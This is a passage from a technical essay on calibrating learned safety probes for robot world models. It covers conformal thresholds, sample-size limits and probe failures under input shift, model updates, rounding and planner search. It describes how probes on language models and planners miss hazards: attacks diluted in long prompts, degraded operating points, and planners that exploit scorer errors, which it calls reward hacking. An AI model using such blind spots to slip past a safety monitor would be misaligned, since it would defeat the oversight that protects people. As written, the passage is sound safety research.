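Developers who can't prove the soundness condition can accept a small miss rate and bound it with conformal calibration. The method comes from conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators pioneered in the 1990s (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, 2026). Developers don't need to know what happens inside the encoder or the probe, but they do need a set of labelled unsafe cases that they didn't use in training and that are exchangeable with the unsafe cases the robot will meet. Cases are exchangeable if reordering them doesn't change their joint probability, as when they all come independently from the same source.

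### Setting the threshold

Suppose the warehouse developers have finished training and want the robot to miss at most 2 per cent of occupied aisles, so the target miss rate δ is 0.02. They then take four steps:

1. They collect n = 499 new images of occupied aisles, or hazards, each from a separate occasion.
2. They compute the probe's score s(z) for each one. A high score means "clear", so the hazards with the highest scores are the most dangerous.
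3. They sort the scores from highest to lowest and compute k = δ(n + 1), rounded down. Here k is 10.
4. They set the threshold τ just above the k-th highest score. If the tenth-highest score is 0.79, τ could be 0.80.

At most nine of the 499 recorded hazards now pass as safe. When the robot meets a new occupied aisle, there are 500 hazards in total, and exchangeability makes the new one equally likely to take any place in the ranking. It can pass the threshold only if it is among the ten highest. Therefore

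P( s(z) ≥ τ | aisle occupied ) ≤ k/(n + 1) ≤ δ.

The argument uses nothing about the probe except that the developers fixed it before they saw the calibration hazards.

Tibshirani and colleagues describe conformal prediction as a test of exchangeability. In the warehouse, it tests the assumption that the new image shows one more occupied aisle like the 499 on record, and the robot enters only if the ranking rejects this assumption at level δ. A high score therefore shows that the image is unlike those of the recorded occupied aisles. The aisle may be empty, or it may contain a person in a situation that nobody recorded.

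### What the bound covers

A probe that outputs random numbers also satisfies the bound. After calibration, it accepts about 2 per cent of occupied aisles and 2 per cent of empty ones. The robot is then almost useless because it enters so few aisles, and those it enters are as likely to contain a person as aisles picked at random. The bound limits the share of occupied aisles that the robot enters, which is different from the share of entered aisles that are occupied. If 2 per cent of all aisles are occupied, then 2 per cent of the aisles entered using the random probe are occupied, compared with about 0.06 per cent for a probe that satisfies the same bound but accepts 70 per cent of the empty aisles.

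The 2 per cent is also an average over calibration sets, and Mootz and colleagues point out that it isn't guaranteed for any particular set. Developers who happen to record easy hazards will set the threshold too low. With 499 independent hazards, roughly 7 per cent of possible calibration sets give a threshold with a true miss rate above 3 per cent.

"Occupied" here means "labelled as occupied". If the labellers overlook a worker crouching behind a box with one arm showing, that image never enters the calibration set. The probe learned from similar labels, so it may well miss the same workers.

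Engineers can also combine the calibrated component with a conventional safety proof. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, did this for an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. Their perception network returns a set of possible positions that contains the true position with a chosen probability. A shield, computed in advance for an aircraft with perfect perception, then permits only actions that it classifies as safe for every position in the set. This method doesn't require a model of how the camera produces its images. But the probability bound holds for a new image from the same distribution as the calibration images, and the shield may change that distribution by influencing which images the camera captures.

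### How many hazards a guarantee needs

The procedure works only if k is at least 1, which requires

n ≥ 1/δ − 1.

With fewer hazards, no finite threshold meets the target, so the robot has to refuse every aisle. Only unsafe cases count, so images of empty aisles don't help, however many there are.

Engineers often use a related rule of thumb called the "rule of three". If a probe's miss rate is p, the chance that it detects all of n independent hazards is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 per cent gives p ≈ 3/n. Developers who observe no misses in n hazards can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the miss rate is below about 3/n.

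| Target miss rate | Minimum for conformal calibration | Hazards without a miss for 95 per cent confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 49 | 149 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 999,999 | about 3 million |
| 1 in 4,000,000 | 3,999,999 | about 12 million |

Conformal calibration needs about a third as many hazards because it guarantees only that the miss rate averaged over all calibration sets meets the target. With the minimum number of hazards, the threshold lies just above the single highest score, and the chance that its true miss rate exceeds p is again (1 − p)ⁿ. With 999 hazards, the true rate therefore has a 37 per cent chance of exceeding 1 in 1,000. Developers who want confidence in the threshold they actually install need the larger number of hazards.

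The last row of the table is the rate the warehouse robot would need to keep expected violations below one per million shifts. A robot that meets four occupied aisles per shift would take a million shifts to record the minimum number of hazards. A fleet of 100 robots working three shifts a day would take about nine years. Developers can't speed this up by using every frame of a video, because consecutive frames are nearly identical. For this reason, Mootz and colleagues took only one hazard from each recording, which left them with 598 hazards.

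Planning several steps ahead further increases the number of hazards needed for calibration. If the probability of an error anywhere in a plan of T steps must not exceed δ, developers commonly allow each step an error probability of δ/T. This keeps the probability of any error at or below δ, whether or not the errors are independent. For a 15-step plan with a total error probability of 1 in 1,000, each step is allowed 1 in 15,000, which requires at least 14,999 hazards. Developers can avoid dividing δ among the steps by calibrating on whole runs and recording only the worst score in each, but each run then counts as a single case.

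*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, makes the classic argument against demonstrating extreme reliability by testing. They consider software that must have at most a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure has to be about 10¹⁰ hours, so testers would expect to wait more than a million years to see one copy fail, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

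Fixing errors as they appear doesn't help enough. In one program from an earlier experiment, the failure probability per input was 0.98 after the first fix and less than 0.001 after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the trend and found that the program would need 23 fixes, and that finding the last error would take about 340,000 years of testing. They also argue that no feasible experiment can show that separately written versions fail independently at such low rates. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concludes that the reliability levels anyone can scientifically justify are "relatively modest".

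Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that testers can run quickly. If a system receives one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time drops to 16 days. The warehouse probe is similar, since it encounters four hazards per shift and a computer can score stored images very quickly. However, the exception depends on a ready supply of realistic inputs with known correct answers. The probe would need labelled images of people in aisles, and collecting those is the slow part. A simulator could generate them quickly, but the test result would depend on how closely its images match those from the real camera.

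### Average and situation-specific guarantees

A probe with a very low average miss rate can still fail every time in a particular situation. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give the example of a doctor who predicts how much a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. The predictions could be right for 95 per cent of patients overall but wrong for every patient under 25. Similarly, if crouching workers make up 1.5 per cent of the hazards, a probe with a miss rate of 2 per cent may miss all of them.

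The developers would prefer a guarantee that holds for each image separately. A theorem in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) rules out a useful guarantee of this kind without further assumptions. Suppose a method returns, for each image, the set of labels it can't exclude, and the robot enters only if "occupied" is not in the set. Suppose also that, for every image and any distribution of images and labels, the set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − δ. If no single image has a positive probability of occurring, then for every image, each label must be in the set with probability at least 1 − δ. With δ = 0.02, the robot would have to refuse every image, even a perfectly clear picture of an empty aisle, with a probability of at least 98 per cent, which is no better than the random probe.

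Two imaginary warehouses illustrate the short proof by Tibshirani and colleagues. They are identical except for one image, x₀, which always comes from an empty aisle in the first warehouse and from an occupied one in the second, perhaps because a worker in grey overalls blends into the shelf. Since x₀ has probability zero, it won't appear in the calibration data. A method that meets the guarantee in the second warehouse must refuse x₀ with probability at least 1 − δ. Because the calibration data look the same in both warehouses, the method must refuse x₀ just as often in the first. The same reasoning applies to any other image.

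The number of possible digital images is finite, so each one can have a tiny positive probability. This makes little practical difference, because a few thousand calibration images will almost never include an exact copy of the next image.

Barber and colleagues cite methods that achieve situation-specific coverage under smoothness assumptions as the sample grows without limit. If the probability of a person being present changes only gradually between similar images, then nearby calibration cases are informative about a new case. For a probe, though, similarity means distance in latent space, where an occupied aisle and an empty one may lie very close together.

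Barber and colleagues also examined a compromise that requires the error rate to stay below δ in every group that makes up at least a share q of the cases. An overall error rate of δq is enough, since a group can't contain more errors than the whole population. To miss at most 2 per cent of hazards in every group that contains at least 1 per cent of them, the warehouse developers would need an overall miss rate of 1 in 5,000 and so at least 4,999 calibration hazards. This solution is crude, but they proved that no method for predicting a quantity can do essentially better if it has to cover every possible group.

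Naming the groups in advance requires much less calibration data. The developers could calibrate separately on standing, crouching and partly hidden workers, with at least 49 hazards in each group for δ = 0.02, and install the highest of the three thresholds. The robot then doesn't need to identify which group a new image belongs to. However, the guarantee covers only the groups the developers chose, and a worker on a ladder may not be in any of them. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) describes several later compromises, including methods that do better in individual situations in practice but still guarantee only the average.

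### The prediction gap

A probe may detect every past failure and still fail to predict the next one, which Kim and colleagues call a prediction gap. In the warehouse, a worker hidden behind the end of a shelf could step into the aisle a second after the robot starts moving. Their example was the opaque bottle of rice, where the colour-only model underestimated the risk of a spill far more often than the model with touch readings.

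They left both world models unchanged and recalibrated the decision rule. The robot's ordinary policy proposed a short sequence of movements, and the model predicted the outcome. The robot went ahead only if the highest predicted failure probability stayed below a threshold, and otherwise held still. To set the threshold, they took 50 recorded spills and noted the failure probability the model had predicted for the movements that caused each one. They aimed to accept at most 12 per cent of movements that cause spills. Since 0.12 × 51 is just over 6, they set the threshold at the sixth-lowest of the 50 values, which was 0.02 for the colour-only model and 0.24 for the model that also received touch readings.

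Kim and colleagues then ran each model 50 times with a full bottle and 50 times with an empty one:

| Pours allowed | Colour only | Colour and touch |
|---|---|---|
| Full bottle (should not pour) | 14% | 14% |
| Empty bottle (harmless) | 18% | 60% |

Both models came close to the target, since 14 per cent is seven pours out of 50 and the target corresponds to six. The colour-only robot did so by refusing most pours. It allowed 14 per cent of pours from full bottles and 18 per cent from empty ones, so, like the random probe, it barely distinguished between them. Calibration had turned its misses into refusals but added no information about what was in the bottle. The touch sensor provided some of that information, but the robot using it still refused 40 per cent of the harmless pours.

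The target was also lenient. With 50 spills, the strictest possible target miss rate was 1 in 51, or about 2 per cent. That rate may be acceptable when the probe is detecting rice spilled on a table, but not when it is detecting people in an aisle.

### Overlap and the refusals a latent state forces

The bottle experiment varied the sensors. In their comparison of three filter designs, Mootz and colleagues kept the sensors the same and varied the encoder, to find out how many refusals are due to the latent state itself. They divide latent states and actions into cells, each containing similar states and actions. If a cell contains both safe and unsafe recorded cases, a filter that makes one decision per cell can avoid the unsafe ones only by refusing the safe ones too. The overlap is the share of safe cases that lie in such mixed cells.

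For example, suppose 100 safe cases fall into three cells. The first has 50 safe cases and no hazards, the second has 30 safe cases and two hazards, and the third has 20 safe cases and ten hazards. The overlap is (30 + 20)/100, or 0.5. A filter that accepts no recorded hazard must refuse the second and third cells, so its refusal rate is at least 0.5. Refusing only those two cells achieves this minimum. Mootz and colleagues prove the general statement with the same counting argument.

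The overlap depends on the size of the cells, and would be zero for any encoder if every cell held a single case. The lower bound also doesn't apply to a trained classifier, which can make different decisions within a cell. The overlap is therefore better for ranking encoders than for predicting how often a real filter will refuse.

The test task was a simulated maze in which a planner pushes a ball towards a goal. In each episode, a block stands at a random place. The encoders receive two camera images along with the ball's position and velocity, so only the images show the block. An action counts as a hazard if the ball touches a wall or the block during the action or while braking afterwards. For each design, Mootz and colleagues trained the same kind of small classifier on the latent state and the action, and calibrated it to δ = 0.02.

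The three latent states come from the planner's unchanged world model, a world model trained jointly on the safety labels, and a separate safety encoder.

| Measure | Planner's latent | Jointly trained latent | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0.96–0.97 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.44–0.46 |
| All hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Block hazards accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |

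All three filters met the target within sampling error. But the filter on the planner's latent state accepted 15.3 per cent of hazards caused by the block, more than seven times the target rate. Its overall miss rate was still 1.8 per cent because most hazards involved the walls, which never move, so the ball's position and velocity are enough to predict them. The guarantee was therefore correct for hazards overall, even though the filter performed worst on the block, the only obstacle the robot had to see.

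A further test confirmed that this encoder had discarded information about the block. Mootz and colleagues built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, which made the same action safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. The filter on the planner's latent state never distinguished the two scenes, refusing the action in both scenes in 484 pairs and accepting it in both in 116. The filter separated 10 per cent of the pairs when it used the jointly trained encoder and 86 per cent when it used the separate safety encoder. Adding labels to the world model's training helped surprisingly little, though this was a single training run with one weighting of the safety loss.

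The safety encoder also made the robot more useful. In episodes where the block left a path to the goal, the planner reached it 72 per cent of the time without a filter, 39 per cent with the filter on its own latent state, and 72 per cent with the filter on the safety encoder. Compared with no filter, the filter on the safety encoder cut collisions with the block from 11 to 1 per cent of all episodes. It cut collisions with walls from 37 to 6 per cent, although the other two filters almost eliminated them.

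The encoder also affects how much a stricter guarantee raises the refusal rate. When Mootz and colleagues tightened δ from 0.02 to 0.002, the rate rose from 30 to 67 per cent on the planner's latent state, but only from 16 to 28 per cent on the safety encoder's. At the stricter level, the same classifier had a refusal rate of 60 per cent even when given the full physical state, including the block's position. That input was missing no information, so a high refusal rate can also come from the classifier.

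The best design in this study therefore moves perception out of the world model and into the safety encoder, a second learned perception system. The encoder is trained on labelled camera images much like an ordinary obstacle detector, except that it also takes the proposed action into account. The world model still plans, but it no longer helps establish whether the way is clear. This may be the most practical option for the warehouse developers, but it leaves them with the same question about a trained network that they would have had without a world model.

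### A theorem about latent states

SLS², a method by Nath and colleagues, combines conformal calibration with a proof about planning. Its main theorem concerns only errors in the latent dynamics, not errors in the safety classifier.

Let e be the difference between the next latent state that the encoder computes and the one that the model predicted. SLS² measures its size by

r = eᵀ Σ⁻¹ e,

where the matrix Σ describes the typical shape of the errors, so that an error counts as large if it is unusual for its direction. Conformal calibration gives a limit q that r exceeds with probability at most δ/T at each of the T steps in a plan. The possible errors at each step then form an ellipsoid around the prediction. Next, a control method called system level synthesis computes how these errors build up over the plan and how far feedback can correct them. The result is a tube around the planned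 path through latent space. The theorem states that the actual latent states stay inside the tube for the whole plan with probability at least 1 − δ. It assumes that the errors in use are exchangeable with the calibration errors and that the planner's error sets and linear approximations are adequate.

The classifier connects this theorem to a physical constraint, which the theorem itself doesn't include. The classifier assigns higher scores to safer latent states. Nath and colleagues calibrate its threshold on held-out images that violate the constraint, and the planner must keep the score above that threshold throughout the tube. In one simulated task, a robot arm must move a cube while keeping its gripper below 9 centimetres. The classifier for this task is a linear probe on a latent state of 12 numbers.

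The comparison with other methods shows that the tubes are valuable. It covered three simulated tasks, with about 35 random starts and goals for each. The robot had to keep a joint angle out of a forbidden range, keep the gripper low while moving the cube, or lift a rope over a bump. The table gives the share of runs without a violation:

| Method | Joint angle | Cube | Rope |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLS² | 100% | 94.3% | 100% |
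| Same constraints, no tubes | 100% | 30.6% | 69.4% |
| Latent safety filter | 100% | 0% | 37.1% |
| Latent Policy Barrier | 0% | 0% | 57.2% |
| No constraints | 0% | 0% | 54.3% |

The latent safety filter follows the design of Nakamura and colleagues, and Latent Policy Barrier steers the planner towards latent states resembling recorded safe ones. The second row is the most informative comparison, because that planner used the same classifier as SLS² but did not allow for errors in the dynamics. Allowing for them raised the share of safe runs on the cube task from 31 to 94 per cent.

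The perfect scores are weaker evidence than they look. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, 35 runs without a violation are compatible with a violation rate of up to about 8 per cent. Nath and colleagues also allowed error rates far higher than a safety-critical system could tolerate, 0.1 on two tasks and 0.4 on the rope task. Even if the 0.4 applies to a whole plan, the theorem guarantees only that the latent states stay in the tube for at least 60 per cent of plans. According to an appendix, the calibration data came from the same expert recordings as the training data. The main text describes the calibration cases as held out, but if the model trained on any of them, its errors there would be too small and the tubes too narrow.

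The simulator has a formula for each of the three constraints. These formulas supplied exact labels for training the classifier and an exact test of whether each run was safe. The warehouse developers could copy the rest of the method, but they would need people to supply the labels.

The classifier's own bound is also harder to apply here than in a filter that checks proposals from an independent planner. Under the bound, the classifier accepts at most a fraction δ of violating states like those in the calibration set. But SLS² plans only through states that the classifier accepts. As long as the tube holds, the classifier has missed every violating state that the robot reaches, so these states are not a random sample of violating states.

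## Probes under distribution shift, model updates and planning

A calibrated threshold limits the miss rate only for hazards like those the developers recorded. In use, the inputs, the network that the probe reads, or the arithmetic that computes the network's activations may change. A planner can also change which cases reach the probe by searching for actions the probe accepts. Any of these changes can alter the error rate, even if the probe's weights and threshold stay the same.

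Most of the measurements come from language models, where companies already use probes to detect harmful requests. These measurements apply to world-model probes only by analogy. In both settings, a small classifier with a fixed threshold reads the activations of a much larger network. But a language model's probe reads activations computed from actual text, while the warehouse probe must also classify latent states that the dynamics model only predicts.

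### Changed inputs

Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe. They trained most of the probes on short prompts and on conversations with several turns. They then tested them on, among other things, very long prompts that bury such a request among whole code repositories. The table gives the share of attacks that each probe missed:

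| Probe | Short prompts | Long prompts | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over the prompt | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% |
| Attention (learned weighting of the prompt) | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% |
| Selected design | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% |

The linear probe collapses largely because it scores every token (a word or part of a word) and averages the scores. Suppose each of the 500 tokens in an attack scores 4 and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens the average is 1.5, so a probe with a threshold of zero flags it. In a prompt of a million tokens the average is −0.998, so the probe misses the attack even though it still scores all 500 attack tokens correctly. An image encoder that averages over patches could dilute the signal from a distant worker in the same way.

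The selected design averages scores over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest average, so harmless text elsewhere in the prompt can't cancel out an attack. But taking the highest score gives longer prompts more chances to trigger a false alarm. One probe that kept the highest token scores missed none of the long attacks but flagged 44 per cent of harmless long prompts.

A probe can do poorly even on kinds of input it was trained on. The training data included conversations that gradually turn malicious, but the selected probe missed about a quarter of those in the test set. Adding long prompts to the training data worked much better, but it made training 22 times as expensive.

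In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) studied a case closer to the warehouse. OpenVLA is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. When they covered part of each image with a black rectangle, the simulated robot succeeded in 17 out of 100 runs, down from 57. They trained a linear probe on OpenVLA's activations to recognise the steps shortly before a failure.

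They measured the probe by AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen positive case (here, a step just before a failure) higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. The probe reached 0.972 on failed runs with the black rectangle, but only 0.689 when they shifted the camera image instead and left the probe unchanged. The 0.972 is probably too high, because the training and test runs shared tasks, starting positions and a random seed.

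Despite its high AUROC, the probe raised frequent warnings on unaltered images. Mahato and Ren set the threshold so that 5 per cent of scores on these images exceeded it, and the probe raised 3.32 separate warnings per run. Some of these warnings may have been correct, since OpenVLA failed in 43 of 100 runs with unaltered images.

A probe can also work well outside its training data. In *Legible Failures*, by Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), language models read a list of eight word pairs, followed by filler, and had to recall which word was paired with a given one. A probe read the correct answer from the model's hidden state, and disagreement between the probe and the model was treated as a sign of error. Without retraining the probe, this signal predicted errors better than the model's own confidence when the vocabulary, the filler text or the amount of filler changed, by an average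 of 0.100 in AUROC (95 per cent interval 0.065 to 0.136). It did better for all six models under each change, and for five of the six when two changes were combined.

This is good evidence against assuming that a probe becomes useless as soon as its inputs change. Its use in a safety argument is limited, though, because a probe can keep its advantage over another detector while both get worse, and because AUROC doesn't measure performance at a particular threshold. The warehouse developers need to know how many occupied aisles the robot will enter at the threshold they installed.

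### A changed model

Developers will want to retrain the world model when they have new recordings. If they start from scratch, the new latent states may be a rotated version of the old ones. In 192 dimensions, a random rotation typically leaves a cosine of about 0.07 between the old probe direction and the correct new one. The old probe would then be close to useless, and any test would reveal this. Further training of the existing model is riskier, because a degraded probe can still score well on the usual measure.

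Suppose the warehouse probe accepts an aisle when its score is at least 0.8, and an update raises every score by 0.4:

| | Scores before the update | Scores after the update |
|---|---|---|
| Four empty aisles | 0.9, 1.1, 1.3, 1.5 | 1.3, 1.5, 1.7, 1.9 |
| Four occupied aisles | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 | 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1 |

The probe makes no mistakes before the update. Afterwards it accepts two of the four occupied aisles, so its miss rate rises from zero to 50 per cent. Every empty aisle still scores higher than every occupied one, so the AUROC is still 1, but the operating point (the pair of error rates at the installed threshold) has changed. A threshold of 1.2 would eliminate the errors.

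In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) found the same pattern in real updates. They trained linear probes to flag harmful prompts, set each threshold to flag 1 per cent of harmless ones, and then replaced the language model with its updated version. They made 18 such comparisons on 16 public updates. In ten, the probe flagged at least twice as many harmless prompts as before, and in one it flagged at most half as many. AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any comparison.

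The largest rise in false alarms came when the developers of Mistral-7B turned it from a raw text predictor into an assistant, and the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01 to 15.12 per cent. A later update of the assistant instead lowered the probe's detection rate from 73.8 to 36.5 per cent, while the AUROC only fell from 0.978 to 0.973. An engineer who checked only AUROC would miss both the rise in false alarms and the drop in detection. In the warehouse, the first kind of change would make the robot stop too often, and the second would send it into occupied aisles.

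Most of the change in the false-alarm rate came from changes in the mean and spread of the scores. In half of the study, Shire and Kim shifted and stretched the old scores of harmless prompts to match the mean and spread of the new ones. This reproduced the change in the false-alarm rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5 per cent of 63 cases. Shifting the scores without stretching them, as in the warehouse example, did so in 73 per cent.

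To repair the threshold, Shire and Kim passed 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the updated model and reset the threshold from the new scores. This brought false alarms back to within 2 per cent of their target rate on average. It needed no new labels, but it didn't always restore detection. For Mistral's first update, the probe caught 35.1 per cent of harmful prompts after the reset, compared with 39.6 per cent before the update. The stored set also has to be free of harmful prompts, since even ten among the 1,000 could ruin the new threshold.

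The warehouse developers care most about misses, so they would use their 499 stored images of occupied aisles instead. They can encode these images with the new world model and repeat the conformal calibration. The bound then applies to the new model if the developers didn't use the images to train or select it. Recalibration covers updates that aren't meant to defeat the probe, but someone could also deliberately train a model to do that.

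### Changed arithmetic

Even the same model can produce slightly different activations on the same input. Computers round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each 0.4 is rounded away, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Graphics processors often add numbers in a different order when the batch size (the number of inputs processed together) changes.

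In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) tested 768 probes on three language models while varying the batch size and the number format. When the probe read the end of the prompt, only 0.076 per cent of verdicts changed. When all numbers were 32-bit and only the batch size varied, none of 201,960 verdicts changed.

More verdicts changed once the models began generating text. A rounding difference can change which of two almost equally likely words a model picks, and the model then continues from different text. With one common 16-bit format, changing the batch size changed the twentieth word in 25 per cent of cases. Verdicts changed in 12.9 per cent of cases where the generated tokens differed, compared with 0.12 to 0.15 per cent where they matched. Most of the changes were therefore caused by the different text rather than directly by rounding.

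If one verdict changes from wrong to right and another from right to wrong, average accuracy stays the same. Khatri found that changes in accuracy understated the number of changed verdicts by a factor of two to nine, and recommends comparing verdicts case by case.

This is the least worrying of the four changes for a world model. Rounding alone reversed only verdicts close to the threshold, so a small extra margin would cover most of them. A planner could still amplify rounding, because when two plans are almost equally good, a rounding difference may change which one it chooses and therefore where the robot goes. Two robots with identical software could then act differently in the same aisle, which would make an accident harder to reproduce.

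### A planner that searches for accepted actions

Suppose the robot stands in front of an occupied aisle and its planner considers 50 ways of driving in, with different speeds and angles. For each one, the world model predicts a latent state and the probe scores it. The probe has a miss rate of 2 per cent. If its errors on the 50 predictions are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one is

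1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64.

If a probe has a 2 per cent chance of error on each candidate and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is 64 per cent with 50 candidates and 99.8 per cent with 300. The probe's error rate is unchanged, but one error is enough to mislead the planner, which discards the candidates on which the probe was right. In practice the errors are correlated, because similar actions lead to similar latent states. If they were perfectly correlated, the chance would stay at 2 per cent, so for 50 candidates it is usually between 2 and 64 per cent.

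Developers could divide the target among a fixed list of candidates, as they do among the steps of a plan. With 50 candidates and a total target of 2 per cent, they would need at least 2,499 calibration hazards. This works only if the candidates come from the same distribution as those hazards. Many planners draw a first batch, keep the candidates with the best scores and draw the next batch around them, so the probe's errors affect the distribution of candidates after the first round.

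Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, measured the effect in simulated robots. Their learned component was a scorer that estimates how well a robot is doing, trained on people's or a simulated teacher's choices between pairs of recordings. It isn't a safety probe, but it has the same role as one inside a planner, since the planner searches for actions to which it gives a high score. At each step, the planner drew 256 action sequences around the plan of a policy that imitates demonstrations. Under "hard search", it gave almost all the weight to the sequences with the highest scores. One task was to open a drawer:

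| Method | Scorer's held-out accuracy | True return | Drawer opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitated policy, no search | – | 898 | 10 of 10 |
| Hard search with the true reward | – | 1,090 | 10 of 10 |
| Hard search, 500 simulated labels | 0.88 | 504 | 11 of 20 |
| Hard search, 300 human labels | 0.97 | 216 | 0 of 20 |

The scorer with the best held-out accuracy gave the worst result. In a recorded run, the arm pulled about 10 centimetres short of the handle. Further tests suggested that the planner needed the correct order of exactly those pairs that the labellers had marked as too close to call. The scorer with an accuracy of 0.88 had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true return on the planner's proposals. These proposals are all variations on one plan, so they differ less obviously than ordinary test pairs do.

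Search sometimes helped. On a window-opening task, it raised the return from 295 to between 375 and 392. With 2,000 simulated labels, it was also safe on the drawer task, but not on a third task. The danger depends on how large the scorer's errors on the proposals are and how hard the planner searches.

Bakshi and Bose prove a bound that makes this precise. Let σ be the standard deviation of the scorer's error across N equally likely proposals. If the planner picks at random among the k proposals with the highest scores, then

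true gain ≥ apparent gain − σ·√(N/k − 1).

Suppose the scores of 256 proposals follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and σ is 0.5. The best proposal scores about 2.8 above the mean, but the correction is 0.5 × 16 = 8, so the guaranteed gain is −5.2. The best 64 proposals average about 1.27 above the mean, with a correction of 0.87, so the guaranteed gain is 0.4. Gentle search therefore provably helps in this example, while hard search might do great damage. These figures are for the worst case, in which the errors inflate the scores of exactly the chosen proposals, and the usual loss is much smaller.

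Other research finds this problem in latent world models too. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) examines how often two common planners, run on released latent world models, produce adversarial plans, which exploit a network's errors. It reports that the models can't detect such plans. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that any case of a planner exploiting a model's errors can be turned into a case of reward hacking, in which a system exploits errors in its stated goal. No equivalent construction exists for turning reward hacking into model exploitation.

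### Calibration on the planner's own proposals

The maze study shows a milder version of the problem. Mootz and colleagues calibrated their filters on random actions and left the extension to a planner's proposals to future work. Their planner didn't use the filter's score in its search, so the search didn't favour actions that the filter wrongly accepted. But the planner could still change the share of hazards from each cause. The filter on the planner's latent state met its overall target but accepted 15.3 per cent of the hazards caused by the block. If a planner avoided the walls so well that the block caused half of its hazards, the same filter would accept at least 7.6 per cent of all its hazards.

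Calibration can still hold in operation when conditions are similar to those used for calibration. In the rice experiment of Kim and colleagues, for example, both filters came close to their target miss rate in operation. Nath and colleagues rely on such a similarity, arguing that the transitions in their expert recordings resemble those the robot encounters during planning. This is plausible for a planner that imitates the experts, but less so the further the planner departs from their behavior.

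One remedy is to collect calibration cases from the planner itself. In the drawer task, Bakshi and Bose kept the number of labels at 500 but spent half of them on the planner's own runs. The return under hard search rose from 504 to 834. When they also used five scorers and penalised disagreement among them, it reached 975, above the imitated policy's return. Another method used only 100 ranked pairs of the planner's proposals to decide how hard to search. It kept 86 to 94 per cent of the imitated policy's return on two tasks, but relied on a simulator that provided the true ranking.

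When a person supplied the ranking instead, the robot opened the drawer in 5 of 10 runs if that person's labels had trained the scorer, and in all 10 if they hadn't. Someone who shares the scorer's blind spot can't reveal it, so the warehouse developers should have people who didn't label the training data label the calibration images, or use position tags that don't depend on anyone's eyesight.

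They could also put mannequins in the aisles, run the planner and record which unsafe actions it proposes. But if the planner uses the probe in its search, each new threshold changes the proposals, so one round of calibration isn't enough. The simpler design keeps the probe out of the planner and uses it only to check finished proposals. Even then, the backup policy of a latent safety filter searches for the action with the highest safety value, and that value comes from the probe.

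### Avoiding unfamiliar states

If errors are most common in unfamiliar situations, a filter could treat those situations as unsafe. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) presents such a filter, called UNISafe. It trains several small networks to predict the next latent state and measures how much their predictions differ. The predictions should differ more where the networks have seen little data. UNISafe counts a state as a failure if the safety classifier rejects it or the difference exceeds a limit, then identifies which earlier actions lead to such failures.

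Checking the predicted latent state alone isn't enough, because a world model may turn an unfamiliar situation into a familiar-looking state. In one example, a simulated car drove into an obstacle, which never happened in the training data, and the model predicted that the car would reappear in a safe place. Seo and colleagues tested detectors on a car whose training data contained no failures. UNISafe, which considers both the latent state and the action, recognised 95 per cent of the unsafe states, compared with 56 per cent for a detector that judged only how common a latent state was. The test favours UNISafe because all the unsafe states were also unfamiliar.

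In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to pull out the middle block of a stack without dropping the top one. The table gives results for 1,000 starting positions:

| Filter | Failure | Neither success nor failure | Time the filter intervened |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent safety filter | 30% | 1% | 7.2% |
| UNISafe | 20% | 8% | 37.7% |

UNISafe cut failures by a third compared with the ordinary latent safety filter, at the price of intervening about five times as often.

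Seo and colleagues set the filter's disagreement limit by conformal calibration on held-out familiar runs, because they cannot sample everything unfamiliar. The resulting guarantee bounds the rate of false alarms, in which the filter mistakes a familiar run for an unfamiliar one, but not the share of unfamiliar hazards it misses, which is the error that matters most in the warehouse. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) also calibrates its detector on familiar states only.

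The method also assumes that the networks disagree wherever the world model is wrong. Seo and colleagues note that predictions can be biased even in familiar regions. They also assume that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and meets no unknown disturbances or visual distractions. Disagreement can't reveal a person whom the encoder has left out of the latent state, since all the networks make their predictions from that state.

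### Adapting to observed errors

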